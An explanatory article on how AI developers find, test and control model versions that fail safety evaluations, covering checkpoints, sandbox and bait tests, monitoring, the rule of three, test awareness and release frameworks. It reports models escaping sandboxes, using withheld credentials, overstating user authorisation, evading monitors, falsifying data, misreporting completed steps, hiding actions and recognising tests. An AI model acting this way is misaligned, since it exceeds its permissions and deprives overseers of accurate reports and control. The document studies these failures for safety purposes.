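# Controlling AI model versions that fail safety evaluations: isolation, tracking and release rules

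## What a model version is and how it can fail a safety test

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long list of numbers, called weights, stored in a file. Training sets the weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Developers produce many such files for each product. They save copies throughout training, create experimental variants, compress the model so that it costs less to run, and keep updating it after release. Testers find that some of these files are unsafe, for example because the model gives working help with a cyberattack or ignores limits on what it may access. Controlling unsafe files means finding them, deciding whether anyone may use them, repairing or isolating them, and tracking their copies and any versions made from them.

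A checkpoint, which some developers call a snapshot, is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. A version is a checkpoint that somebody tests, uses or releases under its own name. A failed version is one that didn't meet the developer's requirements, either in a safety evaluation or in use. Requirements differ between companies, so a version could fail at one company and pass at another with the same test result.

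### From pretraining to a release candidate

Most companies disclose little about the files they save while developing a product. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) is a useful exception. It describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with about 375 billion weights. The team published checkpoints, the files saved during training, from every stage.

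In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific papers. This stage uses most of the computing and gives the model most of its knowledge. The team then averaged the last few checkpoints and continued training from the average. In mid-training, they used the same task on about 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully, and gradually increased the amount of text the model can take in at once to 512,000 tokens.

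Post-training turns a text predictor into a model that can carry out tasks. The K2 Team started from the final mid-training checkpoint and made five specialist models, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included learning when to abstain from answering). It trained each by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checking program scores the outcome, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Merging the five models' weights into one model took a few minutes. The team tested the merged model, found remaining gaps, and addressed them with a last round of training on worked demonstrations. The final steps were compressing the model to make it cheaper to run and checking its safety.

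A release candidate is the version a developer intends to release if it passes the remaining tests, and here it was the product of that last round. By then the team had 68 published checkpoints for this model and 380 for all six, plus 23 compressed builds. The release candidate was merged from five specialists, which all descend from a single checkpoint, and that checkpoint descends from an average of several others. If a fault were discovered in the mid-training checkpoint, every later version would be suspect. If the fault were in one specialist, the team would have to test the release candidate to learn whether it had survived the merge.

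Training engineers use these files to restart a run after a crash, or to try a different recipe when a stage goes badly. For example, when reinforcement learning on mathematics alone made the smallest K2 model's outputs lose their variety, the team switched to alternating rounds of mathematics and coding. Outside researchers use published checkpoints to study how a model develops. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with a published checkpoint roughly every 4 billion tokens, to see when internal patterns linked to character traits first appear. The researchers sampled most densely near the start of training, where they expected the most change.

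Safety testers often want a checkpoint that will never be released to customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. Testers need such a version because refusals would hide what the model can do. Anthropic also gives outside evaluators different versions, some with the training that discourages harmful answers and some without it.

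When a developer's own staff use a model, that counts as internal deployment, whether or not the public ever gets it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a version must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. A model that writes and runs code inside the company can do damage there, so a version's failure can matter long before release.

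The version that testers examine is not always the one that is released. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) states that outside testers received an early snapshot, while the published results describe the final checkpoint unless xAI notes otherwise. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points to a similar gap at Anthropic, which gave METR, an independent evaluator, an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. That mismatch probably made the test more cautious, but a mismatch could as easily make a test less cautious. A test result applies to one checkpoint, so someone has to judge whether it also holds for the next.

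### Weights and the system around them

People almost always use a commercial model as part of a larger system. A system prompt, placed before the conversation, gives the model standing instructions from the developer or from a business that has built a product on the model. Filters, often smaller models, check requests and replies. The model may also have tools, such as web search, a file system or the ability to run code. Safeguards are the protections throughout this system, including refusals that the developer has trained into the weights and the filters and monitoring outside them.

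Anthropic sells one set of weights under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the general public and has filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has some of those filters relaxed, and Anthropic limits direct access to people and organisations it has vetted. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, follow the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model with different weights answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

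The test setting can change the results substantially. xAI found that Grok 4.20 complied with almost none of the harmful requests in its chat test. On AgentHarm, which gives the model tools and explicitly malicious tasks such as fraud, it complied 30% of the time. The two tests contain different requests, so tools may not account for the whole gap. xAI's automated audit of the same model offers a cleaner comparison. In tasks with tools, cooperation with misuse was 18% ordinarily and 32% when the system prompt encouraged it. For the older Grok 4, the figure was 16% in both cases. xAI attributes the difference to the new model being better at following system prompts.

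A system prompt can also make a model's replies safer. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer app, improved the model's replies. Businesses that use the same weights through the API (the programming interface) write their own system prompts and may leave such instructions out.

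The same file can be acceptable in one setting and unacceptable in another, so a test report means little unless the reader knows whether the testers examined the file alone or the whole system. Developers test both; OpenAI, for example, runs its main tests of harmful requests with the outer safeguards switched off, to check that the model behaves well enough without them, and runs its tests for users under 18 with the protections for minors in place. The result for the weights alone matters most where someone may run them outside the company's servers, either because they were stolen or because the developer has published them for download (open weights), since the filters on those servers do not go with the file.

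### Three kinds of failure

#### Dangerous ability without adequate safeguards

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can produce a working attack on a hospital's network in an afternoon from a short description of the network. The model follows instructions and stays within its permissions, but the company's filters catch only half of the requests for such attacks. The model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards or a halt. Nine of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) contain such thresholds.

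In this case, the developer may not need to change the weights, because the missing safeguards are outside them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 after some months of work on its filters, which the company by then considered "robust enough for a general release", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across the board. Better filters work only while the developer controls access to the model. They can't prevent misuse of stolen weights, so the policies METR compared also call for tighter security around the weights.

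#### A bad tendency

Suppose a company tells a coding agent to fix a fault without touching the customer database, but the agent cannot fix the fault under that restriction. It finds a password in a configuration file, uses it to change the database, and reports that it followed the instructions. A filter for harmful requests would not detect this failure, because no user asked for anything harmful.

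In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI treats a model's misalignment as a route to severe harm from cyberattacks that is separate from misuse by people and exists as much during internal development as after release. Restricting what the public can ask does not remove this risk. For the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic ran its alignment assessment on Mythos and wrote in *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* that Fable's alignment would be similar because the underlying model was the same. OpenAI has added monitoring to Astra that can interrupt a bad action in progress, but says explicitly that monitoring cannot replace good alignment in the model itself. Changing a model's tendency to act badly generally requires more or different training, which produces a new version.

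Training can make a large difference, at least on tests. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security gives the share in which each model used passwords or files from outside:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
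| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

OpenAI reports a similar drop. In a test with bait targets in the surrounding security infrastructure, its older GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Some of the drop in Anthropic's figures may be due to better recognition of tests. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often said that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

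#### Safeguards or ordinary behaviour that fall short

Finally, a new version can fail by doing worse at something the previous version did acceptably. Suppose a developer updates a chat assistant to make it warmer, and within days users notice that it praises the plans of people with eating disorders, whom the previous version gently steered towards help. It has gained no dangerous ability and has not exceeded any permission. A filter that stops working after an update is the same kind of failure.

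The quickest remedy is often a rollback, which means putting the earlier version back into service while the developer works out what went wrong. Sometimes a smaller fix is enough, such as changing the system prompt or training the model a little more. The K2 Team found that long training on extended tasks left its small models prone to repeating themselves endlessly, so it added a brief final training stage built from examples of the models' own loops.

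Rollback suits this kind of failure because an earlier version with a better record exists. With a bad tendency, there may be no better earlier version. For example, a company that rolled back from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5 because of 5.1's 21% in the sandbox test would have ended up with 39%.

#### Where the kinds overlap

Real cases do not always fit a single category. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to deal with both a capability threshold and the risk that the model would take unauthorised actions. It delayed parts of the development and release while it worked on filters and alignment training. Mythos 5.1 is harder to classify. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught it on rare occasions working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic puts this and some related behaviour at under 0.01% of monitored outputs, and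 judges that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. This was probably both a faulty safeguard and a bad tendency, because fixing the permission check closes one route but does not remove whatever in the weights led the model to look for one.

### The comparison with a product recall

Makers of physical goods have long had procedures for products that turn out to be dangerous. The European Union's general product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), distinguishes a recall, which aims to get a product back from consumers, from a withdrawal, which keeps products still in the supply chain off the market. It also requires manufacturers to mark their products with a type, batch or serial number, or something equivalent, so that someone who owns a heater can check whether it is one of the faulty ones.

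Recalls work imperfectly even for physical products. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report 2018* (2018) reports an overall correction rate of 65% for 865 cases closed in fiscal years 2014 to 2016, including stock still with manufacturers and shops. *New KID reports show urgent improvements needed* (2024), from the campaign group Kids In Danger, reports a rate of only 22% for children's products already in people's homes. Both figures may understate the hazard removed. The correction rate counts refunds, replacements and repairs, but the US Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* notes that people may throw a cheap product away instead.

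Still, each returned heater leaves one fewer in circulation, while a model is a file, and returning a copy may not reduce the number of copies. The largest K2 model takes up 758 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and every copy works as well as the original. A holder who deletes one copy may have another, and the developer has no sure way to check. Anyone with a remaining copy can make any number of new ones, so a correction rate of 65%, which is respectable for heaters, might not reduce the supply of a failed model.

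A manufacturing fault may affect only one batch of heaters, but identical copies of a model all share the same fault, so there are no good copies to separate from bad ones. Unlike heaters, models also have derivatives. A derivative is a model made from another by further training, merging or compression, or by training on its outputs. It has different weights and often a different name, and it may or may not have inherited the problem.

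Unlike the heater company, the developer of a hosted model can cut off a failed version without asking customers to return anything, because they send requests to its servers and never hold the file. This can count as a recall under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, which defines the term to include taking an AI system out of service or disabling its use, as well as returning it to the provider. With open weights, the developer can do little more than stop offering the download, which is the equivalent of a withdrawal.

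## How developers find out that a version is unsafe

Evidence that a version is unsafe can appear at any time from early training to long after release. During training, developers can examine many outputs, but these come from artificial tasks and from a model that is still changing. Evidence from real work is more informative, but by the time it appears, the model may already have done damage.

### Checks during training

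Reinforcement learning produces transcripts of what the model tried, which developers can check for unsafe behaviour. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, an early 2026 predecessor of the Mythos models described above that it decided not to release generally. An older model summarised the transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers read the summaries and related transcripts at many points during the run. They found that the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that made its task easier. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

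Reviewers can also discover that the training itself caused the problem. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some tasks opened on a login screen but did not supply a password. A model that guessed a common password could continue, so training rewarded guessing. Anthropic then tested its models on tasks that had not had this problem in training, and every production Claude model tried to guess the login details in every run. A wider audit found that about half of the training environments for computer use either rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. Anthropic had checked the environments before using them, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find the ways to cheat.

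Researchers can't easily tell from training records how a model's habits will carry over to real work. Anthropic saw Mythos Preview take shortcuts in training and was concerned, but did not know how that tendency would show up on its own systems.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review before internal use

Anthropic used to let staff work with a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early snapshots could therefore act as coding agents inside the company, sometimes with little human approval of each step. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that in February 2026 Anthropic held a model back for the first time, for 24 hours of alignment testing.

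During those 24 hours, only a small testing group had access, and nobody could use the model in agentic tools such as Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Staff from the alignment, security and interpretability teams (interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model) ran roughly a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They included:

- a large automated audit, in which another model sets up situations that might bring out bad behaviour, and a variant that suppressed the model's internal signs of suspecting a test
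- tests of the model's ability to get around safeguards
- checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities
- measurements of how much the model can work out without writing down any reasoning
- a replay of a week of real prompts from Anthropic's internal coding agents
- a review of recent behaviour in training
- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

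The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leadership reviewed the recommendation and lifted the block. Under pressure, the model had refused to help steal weights or keys, and in one case it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of obeying it. But the snapshot was meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, or submitted proofs it knew were wrong.

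Staff got access to the model on 24 February. Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped similar jobs belonging to everyone else, despite specific warnings to be careful. It put internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. In several cases it got hold of login credentials that the company had deliberately withheld, and in rare cases it tried to hide what it had done.

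Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them, and that it discovered the most concerning behaviours only by monitoring their use. It gives several reasons why the review missed them. The incidents tended to happen in long sessions on networked computers, which the automated auditor simulates poorly. Many were rare, so testers would have needed many transcripts to find them. The small group with access could not reproduce the variety of work that the whole company would later give the model, and the short deadline encouraged them to look for blatant failures. The testers also had not rehearsed on an earlier snapshot, so they had to fix problems with the tests during the review.

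A longer review would have relieved the time pressure, but with so few users it would still have covered a narrow range of work. Anthropic calls the exercise a coarse go/no-go check and plans to repeat it, with rehearsals and more tests inside the software its agents use. The review could probably have stopped a model that readily tried to steal its own weights, but it had little chance of catching something that happens once in 10,000 tasks.

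### Tests of the release candidate

The release candidate usually gets the fullest set of tests. Testers look for bad tendencies by putting the model in situations where breaking a rule would help it finish the job, and counting how often it does so. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a second model that can block risky commands. In one test, OpenAI started each run just after such a block. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the blocked action or tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, the obstacle was an access error or a similar warning, and Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have learned the right behaviour from them.

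These tests work well for failures that the testers have thought of. OpenAI warns that a clean result does not mean the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. For example, Astra attacked none of the bait targets described in the previous section, but that test used only two planted services. The situations are also deliberately difficult, so the failure rates do not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary work.

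For an estimate closer to ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past Codex tasks from its own staff. Astra generated a new last turn for each conversation, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor rated the behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at severity 3 (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, and flagged neither model at severity 4. In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user had asked it to look into duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

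Testers can use a replay to estimate roughly how often ordinary overreach happens in real use. But Astra produced only the last turn of each conversation, so OpenAI could have missed problems that develop over a long session. Customers also use the model differently from OpenAI's staff, and the company regards the results mainly as evidence about internal use.

### Outside testing

Outside testers may think of situations that the developer did not. Astra had a perfect score on the developer's own bait test, but it did much worse in simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In these exercises, someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious action against simulated targets outside the exercise's scope, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs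 (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 of 500.

Outside testers also find problems that developers have missed. In one of thousands of trials, a partner of Anthropic saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox. The partner searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same on that evaluation. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity but acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught this and other recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

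Limited time and access are the main weaknesses of outside testing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning at high volume on only two of those days. AISI did not get to test GPT-5.5's final safeguards properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed an earlier problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not check this itself.

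### Monitored use

Once staff or customers are using a model, the developer can use automated systems to read the transcripts and flag bad behaviour. Only real use provides enough varied work for the rarest failures to appear. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored outputs, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 1 in 500,000. Clear cover-ups appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 Claude Code transcripts, all from earlier versions. A small pilot with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents, which is unsurprising at such low rates.

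Anthropic's monitoring in these cases was offline, so it examined the transcripts only after any damage was done. OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra can alert a person who can stop the work, but only if the monitor recognises the problem. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning contained less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers instructed it to. Fewer flags might therefore mean that a model behaves better or that the monitor misses more. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, but the company expects its confidence in monitoring to fall significantly if later models continue the trend.

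### The checkpoint tested and the checkpoint released

Developers have sometimes tested one version of a model and released another. In December 2024, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 with a safety report, and readers noticed that o1 had scored worse than its preview version on some tests. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, explained that the company had tested an earlier checkpoint for dangerous abilities, and that this checkpoint was worse at following instructions. The released model was therefore more capable than the report suggested.

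In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the o1 report largely described a different model. He worried that the same mistakes could one day lead a company to put a dangerous model in too low a risk category, because a safety decision needs an upper bound on a model's ability and a test on a weaker checkpoint gives a lower bound. He did not think that o1 itself was highly dangerous.

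Developers have since become clearer about which checkpoint they evaluated. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) discloses that all its evaluations used a "near-final release checkpoint", but not what changed afterwards. For Grok 4.20, xAI evaluated the final checkpoint by default. Anthropic follows the same rule in its report on Mythos 5.1 and marks where it discusses earlier snapshots.

Today the gap mostly affects outside testers, such as those who received the early versions of Grok 4.20 and Mythos 5.2 mentioned in the previous section. Apollo likewise tested a near-final version of Astra. One likely reason is that outside testers need days or weeks before the launch, when the developer may still be training the model.

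Tests of an early version can make the final one look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on what the developer changed in between. Anthropic changed Mythos Preview's training in response to incidents in internal use, so tests of only the early version would have made the final one look more reckless than it was. Later training made o1 more capable, so the earlier tests understated the final model's abilities. If a developer doesn't disclose what changed, readers can't tell whether the published results are too harsh or too lenient. Repeating a sample of the tests on the final checkpoint would help, and a file hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) can confirm that two files are identical.

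### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose that a model fails in a fraction *p* of runs, at random. The chance that *n* independent runs all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which such a lucky streak would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 runs produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

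| Failure rate | Runs without a failure needed to rule it out | Chance of seeing a failure in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 0.1% |

OpenAI's replay had no severity-4 flags in 54,218 tasks, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, that bound would allow about 55 such failures daily. The true number may well be zero, but the test is too small to show it.

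Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts for Mythos Preview. Cover-ups appeared in fewer than one in a million transcripts of real use, so that number of tests would probably have missed them even if the tests had been perfectly realistic. In its later report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare to find with any feasible number of tests, and calls this an inherent limitation of testing behaviour.

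The 3/*n* bound also applies only to the kind of run that the testers used. Suppose a developer tests a model on 30,000 short tasks without a failure and concludes that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. But the model fails in 1 of every 100 sessions that last several hours, and such sessions make up 5% of real use. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 2,000, five times the supposed upper bound. Running another million short tasks would lower the calculated bound but not the real rate. Anthropic's automated audit has a gap of this sort because it contains relatively few very long tasks and few in which several agents work together.

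Small changes in the instructions can affect test results as much as the length of the task. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). When the prompt included an explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would do, Apollo found no false labels in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, the second rate is below 0.015%, less than a tenth of the first. A developer that tested only the prompt with the explanation would not have discovered that the model falsified data without it.

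Repeating one scenario many times has a similar weakness. After 10,000 runs, testers know precisely how the model behaves in that scenario but may know little about how it behaves in others. Spreading the same number of runs over many different scenarios is usually better.

Testers can find some failures with far fewer runs by choosing situations that provoke them. In 100 runs of Apollo's research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels 36 times. This shows that the tendency exists, but the 36% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use, where such situations may be very rare. Developers therefore need realistic tests as well.

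### Models that recognise tests

Realistic tasks are less useful if the model can tell it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, and it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content, the model sometimes behaved worse, though it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Its good results therefore came partly from recognising the tests and partly from real improvement.

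Some tests have become hard to use because models recognise them. In the safety report for Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025), Anthropic declined to publish full results from a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model's output often included remarks that it was being tested. Because the set contained many variants of only three scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model recognised them even when its output did not mention it.

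Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during its main set of behavioural tests to detect whether the model suspected a test without saying so. It found evidence that the model had considered this possibility, without mentioning it, in about 29% of transcripts. Given its other evidence, the company judged this rate low enough to trust its overall picture of the model. It had not applied the method to earlier models, so the figure does not show whether the problem had grown. Two months later, Anthropic again reported significant test awareness in Mythos 5, which the model did not always state.

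Most newer figures for test awareness count only what the model writes in its reasoning or replies. xAI reports 9% for Grok 4.20, about the same as for its two predecessors. When OpenAI replayed real tasks, it found signs of test awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In Apollo's staged scenarios, the figure for Astra was 41.1% at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Developers measure awareness in different ways, so these figures do not form a single trend. But the large gap between Astra's results in OpenAI's and Apollo's tests suggests that tasks taken from real work trigger less test awareness than invented ones, although the reasoning settings may also have contributed.

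Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because there was so much test awareness and so little time. OpenAI tried to correct for test awareness by excluding every replayed task in which either model had voiced suspicion that it was being tested. In the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the whole improvement, but the comparison cannot exclude runs in which a model suspected a test and did not write it down.

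Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they aren't real, the 12% figure overstates the danger. AISI is running further experiments to find out whether this is the case. One reason not to dismiss the result in the meantime is that, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, and then acted outside their permitted scope.

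## Developers' written rules for release and internal use

Several large developers have written rules for how to respond to safety test results. The rules specify in advance which model abilities require stronger safeguards and who may approve a release. They began as voluntary promises, and most of their content is still voluntary, although California law requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. METR compared twelve of these policies in December 2025 and found that nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development.

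### How a test result leads to a decision

A release rule needs a trigger, usually a capability threshold, and a set of safeguards that the developer must have in place once a model reaches it. The rule should also specify who decides whether the safeguards are good enough, who can overrule that person, and what staff may do with the model in the meantime. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers all of these.

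Suppose OpenAI trains a model that is much better at hacking than its predecessor. Staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. They test a variant that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available tools, because a determined attacker would also try to get the most out of the model. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since people may later find better ways to use the same weights.

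The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group weighs all the evidence, so a high score alone does not decide the outcome. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, for example by outside experts.

If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report that lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, matches each one with safeguards, and estimates the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or, if it finds the safeguards insufficient, propose stronger ones or a narrower release.

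The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reject the group's advice or act without it. The board is the only check above the chief executive. It can reverse decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The framework covers three areas and has two thresholds in each.

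| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
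| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

If a model reaches High, OpenAI may continue developing it under tighter security but must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In all three areas, it must "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

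OpenAI's framework contains no safeguard standard for Critical models. Its appendix of example safeguards covers only High models, and in April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 1 September 2026, the company designated Astra as its first Critical model and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release under the existing framework. It described many of those safeguards publicly, but outsiders had no published Critical standard to compare them with.

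OpenAI had by then promised a revision. In July 2026, agents running one of its hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would extend the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the safety documentation the company wants before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them.

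OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version yet, so the April 2025 text is still the latest. The company still uses that text's levels. In November, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, it rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, as Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements such as those of the EU AI Act.

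These rules do not apply to many failed versions. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chat assistant that starts praising the plans of people with eating disorders could hurt many users without reaching any threshold. OpenAI handles such problems through other policies, and Anthropic likewise limits its framework to catastrophic risks.

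### Anthropic's changed commitment to pause

Anthropic's framework used to include a promise to stop if protections were inadequate, regardless of what other companies did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from September 2023, matched levels of ability with required protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the promise as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

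Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The latest version appears to be 3.4, in force since 8 July. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic supports but will not promise to follow if other developers don't.

The policy has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, the ability of a misaligned model to commit serious sabotage in a high-stakes setting, and automated research. At each threshold, the measures recommended for the industry can differ a good deal from those Anthropic plans for itself. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, the policy recommends that its developer make a strong argument that even well-funded groups could not reliably get around the safeguards or misuse stolen weights. This would probably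 require security close to SL4, a demanding level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures to more kinds of use. Version 2.2 of the policy had excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security was meant to stop.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the total risk from AI depends on every leading developer, so one company cannot make the world safe by controlling only its own models. If one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence the rest of the industry. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this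 situation had not arisen when it changed the policy, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

But if every developer refuses to pause because others might continue, none will pause, even if all would prefer a general pause. A public promise to pause also gives competitors and governments some evidence that at least one company would accept the drawbacks of pausing. Anthropic dropped its promise before it had faced the situation it feared.

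Anthropic's argument is stronger against an open-ended commitment to pause, which is what it had, than against a short delay to fix a specific problem. A company that stopped for two years might well lose its influence, but after a month it would still have its existing models, researchers and customers. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and was preparing its next release by 1 September.

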